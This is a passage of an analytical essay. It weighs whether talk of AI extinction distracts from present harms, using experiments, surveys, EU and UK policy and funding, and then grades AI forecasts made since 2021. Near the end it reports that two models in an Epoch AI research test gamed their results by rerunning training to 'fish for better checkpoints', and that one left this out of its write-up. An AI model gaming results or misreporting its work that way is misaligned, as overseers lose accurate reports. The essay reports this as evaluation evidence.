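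Siddarth and colleagues make their strongest case on incentives, arguing that tax rules that make machines cheaper to employ than people artificially speed up automation. Acemoglu wants governments to reconsider how they tax wages and capital gains, limit the dominance of large technology companies and give workers more say. Aghion and Bunel, who are much more optimistic about growth, also want stronger competition policy, because a few companies already control the data and computing power that new firms need. Among the surveyed economists, 71.8% supported retraining people who leave jobs at high risk of automation, but they gave it only a 10% chance of becoming policy.

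Employers can use a language model to help support agents, as they did with the agents who got suggested replies, or to answer customers without them. How much policy can influence that choice depends on the difference in cost. When a machine costs $19 an hour and a worker costs $20, a small change in tax can keep the worker in the job, and by the footnote's reasoning that is also when keeping the worker does the most good. When a call costs $2 with a person and a few cents with a machine that handles it equally well, no plausible tax would make the person cheaper. Governments could still decide how to share the savings and whether some customers have a right to talk to a person.

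## Whether talk of superintelligence draws attention from present harms

According to the distraction claim, present harms such as job losses in call centres get too little attention because people are talking about superintelligence. The claim covers two possible effects. Someone who reads about human extinction might worry less about losing a job, or a government might spend money and staff time on future models instead of on protecting workers. Either could happen without the other, since voters can stay worried about their jobs while ministers fund something else. A survey of the public can therefore test only the effect on individuals.

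### Five headlines and a questionnaire

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi used three online experiments with 10,800 participants to test whether such narratives distract people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, and nobody took part twice.

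One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, each with a short opening text. Another read about AI's current harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes. In the later studies, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be.

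The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average rating. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran.

| Rating | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | not asked | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause present harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | not asked | +0.12 |
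| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

People who had read about extinction thought AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. They did not think it was less capable of doing harm now, and in the February study they thought it was more capable of doing so. In every group of the June study, participants rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

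One result suggests distraction. In May, the extinction headlines lowered the rated impact of present harms by 0.42 points, which narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051). The June study found a small rise instead. Judging by its p-value, the true effect in that sample was roughly between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4, so a drop as large as May's is unlikely there. But the June study was not an exact repeat, because it had no British participants and everyone rated every statement, whereas in May each person rated one statement of each kind.

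The article's title is therefore a little stronger than its results. Hoes and Gilardi say only that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said more cautiously that a debate about distant dangers does not "automatically" make people less alert to current ones.

Five headlines in one sitting are also a weak substitute for years of news coverage, and the article reports no follow-up a month later. The questionnaire reminded everyone of present harms by asking about them. In ordinary life, someone who reads about extinction may never see an article on biased hiring software because an editor dropped it to make room. A rating scale also lets a participant give both dangers a ten, while rankings and petitions come closer to requiring a choice. Hoes and Gilardi collected rankings and petition responses too, but their article concentrates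 on the ratings.

### Stories about health apps

A much smaller experiment suggests that imagining harm can widen people's attention. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 45 participants to fill in a form describing an AI health tool's uses, benefits and possible harms. One group only filled in the form. Another first read short AI-written stories in which such a tool helps or hurts someone, and a third discussed the stories with simulated experts before starting.

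The researchers sorted the harms into 17 types. In the control group, 79.1% of the answers fell into just three: worse health or well-being, loss of a service or benefit, and loss of privacy. To measure how widely the answers spread, Zhao and colleagues used Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of answers that named harm i. If participants had named all 17 types equally often, H would be 4.09. It was 2.33 in the control group, 2.93 with stories, and 3.70 with stories and discussion. Those figures correspond to about five, eight and thirteen equally common types of harm. Only the discussion group named cultural harms, political harms or violence that technology makes easier.

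Naming more harms doesn't mean naming the right ones, and some participants may have repeated what they had just got from a story or a simulated expert. The two people who sorted the answers agreed only moderately, and most participants had technical backgrounds. The tools were also close to existing products, such as an app that estimates heart rate from a phone's camera. A story about a stress monitor that misreads a patient's culture naturally leads readers to think about other patients. A story about a machine that escapes human control might not, and Zhao and colleagues didn't test one.

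### What people say they worry about

Surveys can't show what causes Americans' worries about AI, but they show that one worry has not replaced another. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports from a June 2026 survey that concern about AI in general and about job losses had both risen. According to TechSpot's *Pew survey* (2026), 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, and 71% expected AI to leave fewer jobs.

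YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals worried about extinction also rose, from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. This fear does not seem to have displaced liberals' concern about AI's other risks. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats call AI's risks very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans.

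Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. News about layoffs, new products and politics in those years could easily have affected these attitudes more than anything people read about superintelligence.

People who fear extinction from AI may fear other things more. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published in September 2026, 73% of respondents were concerned that AI might threaten human survival. The university's Brian O'Neill said that Americans were nonetheless "much more worried about AI being used by people to do harm to others".

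*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a July 2023 poll in which 70% of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war. Respondents could agree without saying what they would give up to reduce that risk.

Experts' concerns don't divide neatly between present and future harms either. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, asked 120 machine-learning researchers and 400 American voters to rate 18 risks. Voters rated the risks as more likely and more damaging than the researchers did, but both groups rated existential risks as less likely than the others and more damaging if they happened. Hoes and Gilardi's participants, by contrast, rated the impact of existential and present harms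 about the same. This is odd if they took extinction literally, and suggests that ratings of "impact" are hard to interpret.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose, from a list of 24 kinds of risk, the three that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of the experts, followed by centralization of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%, so no single risk dominated. Centralization of power is also one of the 2021 paper's three complaints about actually existing AI, and it is as much a present concern as a future one.

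Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience of machine learning. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. These figures total more than 100%, so at least 19% agreed with both. The two views are compatible because someone could use a system well short of AGI to help make a weapon. However, only about a tenth of the people Field invited took part, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues had to write to 8,000 researchers to get their 120 participants.

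In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, and that concern rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people. Several of the researchers work for organisations that want the public to press for regulation, so they have a practical reason to care which message works. If the paper is right, people who fear a catastrophe have a reason to talk more about present harms.

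### What an effect on institutions would require

Governments and foundations have budgets, so a real trade-off between future risks and present harms is easier to imagine for them. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) list four effects that critics attribute to talk of extinction: more hype and investment, more influence for executives who want to regulate themselves, corporate messages about the future, and laws about AI that doesn't exist yet. They say that to support the distraction claim, critics must show that each effect is happening, that talk of extinction caused it, and that it takes effort away from present harms.

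Swoboda and colleagues think talk of superintelligence usually doesn't cause the effects that critics attribute to it. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the funding and the fear of superintelligence. Executives also dominated policy debates about tobacco and energy, even though they played down the dangers. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

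Swoboda and colleagues break up the claim usefully, but they mainly show that critics haven't proved their case. They note that search interest in AI ethics held steady or grew while extinction was in the news, but we don't know how much it would have grown otherwise. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 call to pause AI training, so they aren't disinterested. They concede that some trade-offs are real. Cleaning biased and toxic material out of training data helps with present harms but might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe, and it takes up time that engineers could spend on preventing one.

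In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) see institutional attention being drawn away from present harms. They describe a "visibility gap" between the harms researchers have documented and the speculative risks governments discussed in 2023 at Britain's AI Safety Summit and in the G7's Hiroshima process. To map the documented harms, they reviewed 167 academic papers and sorted the harms into 14 categories, from discrimination to environmental damage. A substantial group of the papers dealt with bias.

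Domínguez Hernández and colleagues sorted academic papers into categories but did not do the same for the summit's or the G7's documents, so the size of the gap is unknown. They are probably right about the summit, where three of the four roundtables on risk concerned catastrophic dangers or closely related ones, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness together. The organisers said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation. A count of academic papers can't show whether those processes then did less because of the summit.

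Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) offer some evidence that talk of extinction reached people in power. In September 2023 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated a warning about the "risk of extinction from AI" to the European Parliament. A year later the Commission chose Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shares that worry, to chair a working group on its code of practice for general-purpose models. Bareis and colleagues are less convincing on the United States. They credit the investor Marc Andreessen, among others, with helping to put existential risk at the centre of policy, but they also call him an accelerationist, and he has publicly ridiculed such fears.

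### Britain's change of name

Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce began in 2023 with £100 million and became the AI Safety Institute that November. At first its work included studying AI's effects on society, and it brought in Siddarth and Saffron Huang for this. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would study how people might use AI for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

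Here an institution openly gave a present harm lower priority, as the distraction claim predicts. But fraud and abuse images, which are also present harms, gained a dedicated team. Talk of superintelligence is also a poor explanation for the change, because the government dropped the word "safety" at the same time and presented the new name as serving national security and economic growth, goals that could have led to the same decision without any talk of superintelligence.

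The funding figures don't clearly show that talk of extinction drew money away from present harms. In February 2024 the government announced £10 million to help existing regulators, which handle matters such as data protection, prepare for AI, a tenth of what the taskforce had received. But the regulators already had staff and budgets, while the taskforce had to build a laboratory from nothing. It is also far from clear that the Treasury would have given the £100 million to regulators if nobody had mentioned extinction. The money might have gone to hospitals or roads, or stayed unspent.

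*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords called fears that AI threatens human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from immediate problems such as cyberattacks and disinformation. The Lords added that nobody could rule out a catastrophe.

### One law with two agendas

The European Union's AI Act allows a rough comparison of legislation before and after extinction from AI became a common subject in European politics. The Commission published its draft in April 2021, two years before that change, and legislators agreed on the final text after it.

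The draft EU AI Act prohibited four kinds of practice, including social scoring by public authorities and systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities. The final law prohibits eight. Legislators added bans on building face databases by scraping images from the internet and, with some exceptions, on software that infers emotions at work or in schools. They also kept rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and policing. Over the same period, they added requirements for companies that make general-purpose models posing "systemic risk" to test those models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk, and Grok 4 used about 50 times that many.

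Even the systemic-risk provisions cover more than superintelligence. The law defines systemic risk to include damage to fundamental rights, and its preamble mentions discrimination and disinformation alongside loss of control. The code of practice is narrower and requires companies to examine four risks in every case: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

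Attention to catastrophe did not stop legislators from strengthening the bans in the EU's AI Act, though they might have gone further without that attention. They also weakened some protections, for instance by letting companies argue that a system on the high-risk list isn't high-risk. The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but that November the Commission proposed postponing many of the high-risk rules by up to 16 months. That difference could be a sign of distraction, but lobbying over costs explains it at least as well as fear of superintelligence does. The Commission blamed unfinished technical standards and presented the delay as a way to make compliance easier for businesses.

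In the United States, efforts to address AI's present harms and its possible catastrophic risks have gained and lost ground together. President Biden's 2023 executive order covered both, and President Trump revoked all of it in January 2025. That autumn, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law on catastrophic risks from frontier models and, within weeks, another on companion chatbots. The same people often support both causes. Siddarth and 23 others wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper on managing dangers from the most capable models, while her nonprofit was asking members of the public what values they wanted in a chatbot.

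### Research money

Funding would be the most direct test, but the available figures are patchy. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which studies bias in AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, a few months after the best-known statement on extinction from AI, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years. This raised the group's yearly funding from the foundation from about $114,000 to $443,000. The foundation's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which also works on present harms, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000.

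On November 1, 2023, the day Britain's summit opened, ten American foundations announced that they would give more than $200 million to work on AI's present effects. They set no timetable, so the sum can't be compared year by year with the $336 million that Open Philanthropy has given to AI safety. Some of the ten may have acted because they thought the summit had the wrong priorities, in which case talk of extinction would have increased funding for work on present harms.

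These examples make a sudden collapse in funding unlikely. They don't rule out a slower shift, because foundations plan grants many months ahead and two well-known organisations are a poor sample. The figures also don't include a doctoral student who chooses to work on controlling future models instead of on biased welfare software, though that choice may decide what the student works on for the next ten years.

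### Measuring what would have happened otherwise

In both the experiments and the policy records, concern about the future and concern about the present have mostly risen together. For individuals, this is fairly good evidence that talk of superintelligence doesn't distract from present harms, because Hoes and Gilardi had a control group. The policy records can't show whether attention to present harms might have grown more without such talk, because they have no comparable group.

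Suppose British regulators had 20 people working on discrimination by AI before the summit and 30 two years later, while a similar country, where ministers hardly mentioned extinction, went from 20 to 45. Britain would then have 15 fewer people on this work than if it had added as many as the other country. Researchers could calculate this difference from real staffing figures for several countries, although they would have to check that staffing had been following similar trends beforehand. Nobody appears to have published such figures.

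Grant records would help more if they included rejected applications. Outsiders could then count how often a foundation turned down a project on biased hiring to fund one on loss of control. If the runner-up was usually another safety project, or had nothing to do with AI, the distraction claim would look much weaker. Foundations rarely publish this information, but they could give it to researchers in confidence.

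Researchers could also run an experiment with legislators by offering briefings to many legislative offices and choosing at random which hear about extinction, which about present harms and which about both. They could then count the questions, amendments and bills each office produced over the following year. Legislators have limited time, so this would test whether the two topics compete for it, which Hoes and Gilardi's questionnaire couldn't do with rating scales.

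A smaller piece of evidence could come from the British institute's personnel files, which should show whether the people who worked on bias before February 2025 moved to work on fraud or cyberattacks, or left government.

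## How forecasts made since 2021 have turned out

Critics of AI speculation, including O'Sullivan, complain that nobody holds the forecasters to account. Many forecasts from around the time of the 2021 paper covered dates that have now passed, so we can check whether those forecasts were useful. A strict rule adopted in December 2021 to discuss only present capabilities would have kept all of them out of public discussion, including some that would have prepared people for ChatGPT and others that would only have misled them.

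### Forecasts that were too cautious

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, organised a tournament in which forecasters predicted AI's future scores on standard tests. One test was MATH, a set of high-school competition problems on which the best model then scored about 7%. The forecasters expected about 13% by the middle of 2022, but Google's Minerva model reached about 50%, close to what they had expected for 2025. They overestimated how quickly researchers would make image classifiers resist deliberate tampering.

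AI models took only a little longer to do well on FrontierMath, a much harder test from Epoch AI. When it came out in November 2024, the mathematician Terence Tao expected AI to need at least several years to solve its problems. Epoch AI added an even harder set, Tier 4, in July 2025, and the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, the Chinese technology site QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version.

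AI has since solved famous problems whose answers nobody knew. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Claude found the proof with Alpöge's guidance, the newsletter Understanding AI reported. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. Alpöge says he steered the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Three days later, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s that is an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem.

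A writer in December 2021 could correctly have said that the best models were poor at school mathematics, but that would have been little help to a student choosing a doctoral topic to work on for the next five years.

Some forecasters went wrong because they underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published a forecast of when AI would transform the world. According to a review quoted in the comments on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, Cotra and another forecaster, Tom Davidson, came close on spending and the price of computation, but they expected algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was 200%. Over five years, the first rate multiplies efficiency by 3.7 and the second by 243. The 30% estimate came mainly from one paper about a single image-recognition task.

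Cotra later made forecasts for 2025. She reports in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that they were somewhat too high on test scores and much too low on AI companies' revenue. For 2026, she forecast the longest software task that AI could complete half the time, measured by how long a person would need. She writes in the newsletter's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that this forecast already looked too cautious by early March.

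### A scenario from August 2021

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project and led the writing of *AI 2027*, wrote the most detailed forecast of the period. *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) is an imagined history of each year from 2022 to 2026, in which he treated each finished year as fact before imagining the next. He expected reality to diverge from it quickly.

He reviewed the result with Collier (2026) in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. The table combines their judgements with the public record.

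| Year | Forecast | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Companies turn large models into chatbots that are fun but erratic | ChatGPT came out that November | Right |
| 2023 | Revenue covers the cost of training within about a year | OpenAI's revenue reached about $2 billion a year, and training cost upwards of $100 million | Right |
| 2023 | Self-driving cars are not coming soon | Waymo began selling driverless rides in San Francisco | Too cautious |
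| 2024 | Nobody trains a substantially bigger model | Companies trained some bigger models but also turned to efficiency | Disputed |
| 2024 | Chatbots' growth slows and the hype fades | ChatGPT kept growing quickly | Wrong |
| 2024 | New factories ease the chip shortage | The factories were late and the shortage grew worse | Wrong |
| 2024 | The US and China fight over chips, with export controls | American controls began in October 2022 | Right, but two years late |
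| 2024 | Campaigns make heavy use of AI persuasion before Kamala Harris's election | Little sign of this, and Harris lost | Wrong |
| 2025 | AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as experts | Meta's Cicero did so in 2022, against people who didn't know it was a machine | Three years late |
| 2025 | Developers let models work longer before answering instead of making them bigger | Reasoning models work this way | Right |
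| 2025 | Safety researchers tempt AI to misbehave, then argue over the results | They did | Right |
| 2026 | Useful AI assistants arrive, trained partly on games | They arrived, trained on mathematics, coding and web research | Right product, wrong method |
| 2026 | Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots | More than a billion do | Too cautious |
| 2026 | The internet splits into ideological territories, each with its own software | It did not | Wrong |
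| 2026 | AI has not sped up world economic growth | No clear effect so far | Right so far |

This is a remarkable record for a document written when the best-known language model was GPT-3. Kokotajlo did well on what models would do and how developers would build them, but badly on factories, elections and the public's reaction. Narayanan and Kapoor had noticed the same weakness. In the interview, Kokotajlo says that he "basically missed" on propaganda, but he also says he doesn't know how much of it bots now produce, so his warning may have been more accurate than it looks.

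*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" so far* (2025) is an earlier grading that covered only the years 2022 to 2024. One person extracted 35 predictions and judged 19 of them right. By the yearly counts, nine more were partly right or ambiguous and seven were wrong. The grader spent about an hour, mostly relied on intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, one of Kokotajlo's colleagues. Some predictions, such as "the hype is building", would be hard to mark wrong. The grader also counted the forecast about bigger models among the most impressive hits, while Collier lists it among what didn't happen.

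Kokotajlo wrote in a later note that his unfinished chapter for 2027 had AI taking over, with a singularity between 2027 and 2029. Most admirers of the scenario probably don't know this. Readers who expected AGI decades later than that had told him the published part seemed about right, and he thought they hadn't noticed where it was heading. The record so far is a reason to take his methods seriously, but it doesn't test his most important prediction.

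### Forecasts that were too bold

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told an audience in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though it might take ten. Ten years later, hospitals want more radiologists than before. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had meant only the reading of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Reading images is only part of a radiologist's job, so stopping training would have been a mistake even if he had been right about the software. If medical schools had followed his advice, patients would now be waiting longer for their scans.

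Heads of AI companies have also predicted advances too early. In April 2024 Elon Musk said that AI smarter than the smartest person would probably arrive the next year, or within two years. Kokotajlo told Collier that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and several people at OpenAI and Anthropic had also expected AGI by now. Today's models are remarkably capable, but they still fall short of AGI on everyday work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it sets for an employee.

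*2025 in AI predictions* lists smaller forecasting errors. One person expected a model to score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, by the end of 2025, but the best score by then was 37.2%. Another expected that within six months a small model would match GPT-4 while learning continuously from what it read, but none did.

Overly bold forecasts cause different problems from overly cautious ones. A government that believed Musk might have neglected to train teachers, and one that trusted the forecasters' predictions for the MATH benchmark would have been surprised by how soon students had software that could do their homework.

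### A test of the intelligence explosion

In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), Mohamed El Louadi of the University of Tunis asked whether the intelligence explosion described by I. J. Good had begun. El Louadi examined the record of 2023 to 2025 and found no system that had kept improving itself without people. Experiments produced modest gains that levelled off after one or two rounds, and human researchers had thought of every major new design.

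This seems right on the strict question. Google DeepMind had reported in May 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. AI was therefore already contributing to its own development, but a single gain of 1% is far from an explosion.

El Louadi's two graphs add much less than they appear to. The first plots the error of leading models from 2012 to 2025 and shows no sudden change of direction. But the line doesn't show measured errors. El Louadi took the growth in training compute and converted it into a predicted error with a scaling law, which says that the error L falls as a fixed power of the compute C:

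L = kC^(−α).

If compute grows by the same factor g every year, then after t years

log L = constant − (α log g) × t.

This line is straight regardless of what the models can do. If one laboratory's AI had invented far better training methods and another's had invented nothing, their lines on this graph would be identical as long as both used the same amount of compute. The graph can't show AI speeding up research, because the formula doesn't account for better ideas.

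The second graph shows annual spending rising from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly improvement on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But the best models were already scoring near 90%, and scores can't exceed 100%, so the gains had to shrink however much the models improved.

El Louadi also treats sixty years without an intelligence explosion as evidence that one is unlikely soon. But for nearly all of that time, no program could do useful AI research, so those years are weak evidence about programs that can. He concedes near the end that data up to 2025 don't rule out later acceleration. That concession deserves more weight than he gives it, since he ranks superintelligence below present harms partly because nobody has yet observed self-improvement.

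### Faster research at Anthropic

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the evaluator METR found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The faster period therefore began just before El Louadi's paper, dated 30 November 2025, so a careful reader could have agreed with him then and been out of date within a year.

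METR's team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, interviewed roughly 15 employees and examined data on staffing, computing and unreleased models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the tests are analysed, and that including other companies' models lowers the result to 1.4 times. Most of the tests also have clear right answers, unlike much real work.

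Outsiders can't settle these doubts by looking at the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of what the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The evaluators were still free to publish their main conclusions. The direction of the change is probably right, even if "twice" is not.

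Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company crosses it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI helped much, and if AI is a plausible cause. Cotra thought METR's findings showed that Anthropic had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. On November 10 Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold for dramatic acceleration, because of what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

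### An invention that AI could not match

A month before METR published its assessment, Epoch AI tested whether AI could do a whole research project alone (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave each of two models 3,000 hours of GPU time and the task of inventing a new way to improve a trained model. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent method by human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its past mistakes. The two models had not seen the paper on that method and could not search the internet.

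On a generous reading, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But its version made training much slower, and Epoch AI reduced the figure to 15% after adjusting for time and excluding gains from outside the task. Even that gain seems to have come from older methods Sol already had. Anthropic's Fable 5 produced no improvement.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored well by chance, and Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol didn't mention the repeats in its write-up. Two newer models probably knew the human method from their training data but still fell short of it.

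This was one task based on one paper, so the percentages say little about AI research in general. But the result fits METR's finding better than it first seems to, because people at Anthropic work alongside the models. Suppose writing code and running experiments take up 60% of a research project, and AI makes that part six times as fast. The project then takes

0.4 + 0.6 ÷ 6 = 0.5

of the time it used to. Progress doubles, although people still have every idea themselves.

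In this example, even instant coding could speed up the project by only 2.5 times, because the work left to people would still take 40% of the original time. A much larger acceleration would require AI to take over choosing and judging ideas, which is what Epoch AI tested. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating over the next year, so AI may take over that part soon. Owen and Bye plan to repeat Epoch AI's test with new human inventions, which would be a good way to find out.

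### Picking winners after the race

Choosing examples after the results are in can easily make forecasters look brilliant or foolish. If 1,000 people each answered ten yes-or-no questions about AI by tossing a coin, on average about one of them would get all ten right. A journalist who interviewed only that person would find a perfect record that was due entirely to luck.

Kokotajlo did far better than chance, but he wrote his scenario for a workshop where other people also wrote scenarios, and hardly anyone discusses theirs. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that he "got it all right" before listing several misses, and its author, Scott Alexander, helped write Kokotajlo's next scenario. Hinton's prediction about radiologists has become famous for being wrong. Kokotajlo told Collier that people who were too bullish are a clear minority compared with those who dismissed AGI for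 years. He may be right, but he didn't count them. He has also asked critics who judge the scenario in hindsight to show a forecast of their own from 2021 that was as detailed and more accurate. That is a fair defence of his judgement, but it doesn't make the scenario more accurate.

The tournament on MATH avoids most of this problem, because the organisers chose the questions and recorded every answer before anyone knew the result. Its question named a test, a date and a score, so nobody could dispute afterwards who was right. Cotra's forecast that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026 was harder to judge. By the middle of the year she thought it had failed, but when she checked, the case was more ambiguous. Judging a forecast like that depends on which journals count and how much help a person may give.

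Forecasters should also give a probability, so that a confident mistake costs more than a hesitant one. A common measure is the Brier score,

(p − x)²,

where p is the probability given and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Someone who gives 50% to an event that happens scores 0.25, and someone who gives it 4% scores 0.92. One bad score proves little, because events with a 4% chance do happen, but a long series of them would show that the forecaster is overconfident.

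Claims about present AI can be just as hard to check. In May 2026 Google announced that its AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor and Narayanan, with three co-authors, pointed out that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google hadn't clearly defined what counted as human help. Google released neither the code nor the agents' logs, so outsiders couldn't tell how much the agents had copied from existing systems. A strict present-capabilities rule would allow Google's announcement and exclude the tournament's forecast on MATH, though the forecast was much easier to test. The weak rule handles both better because it requires evidence for claims about the present and the future alike.

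### Expert dates in late 2026

The AI Futures Project publishes its forecasts often enough for people to see how they change. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's middle estimate for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported only slightly earlier dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and said they felt somewhat more confident.

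Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply changed their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect that 2027 will bring a "superhuman AI researcher", which they define roughly as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main reason is METR's assessment, from which they calculate that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

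They deserve credit for publishing that failure, but it should also lower confidence in the new dates. They have had to revise their model heavily after one report, and most of that report's key evidence is secret.

Others who follow AI closely expect a longer wait. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had earlier put superintelligence most of a decade away, said in November that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030. In a debate on Patel's podcast on November 27, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as a middle estimate for full automation. Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

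The dates 2027 and 2040 refer to different milestones, so they make the two sides look further apart than they are. Their forecasts of when AI will surpass the best human experts are more comparable. The AI Futures Project gives at least a 35% chance that this will happen before 2028, and Erdil still gives about a 20% chance that it will happen before 2029, about two years from now.

The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 will be the first to reach its date, but it may be hard to score. It assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much, and people could disagree about whether a slowdown was large enough to break that assumption. Its milestone also depends on which researchers a company would rather keep, and a company may never have to make that choice or may not disclose it.
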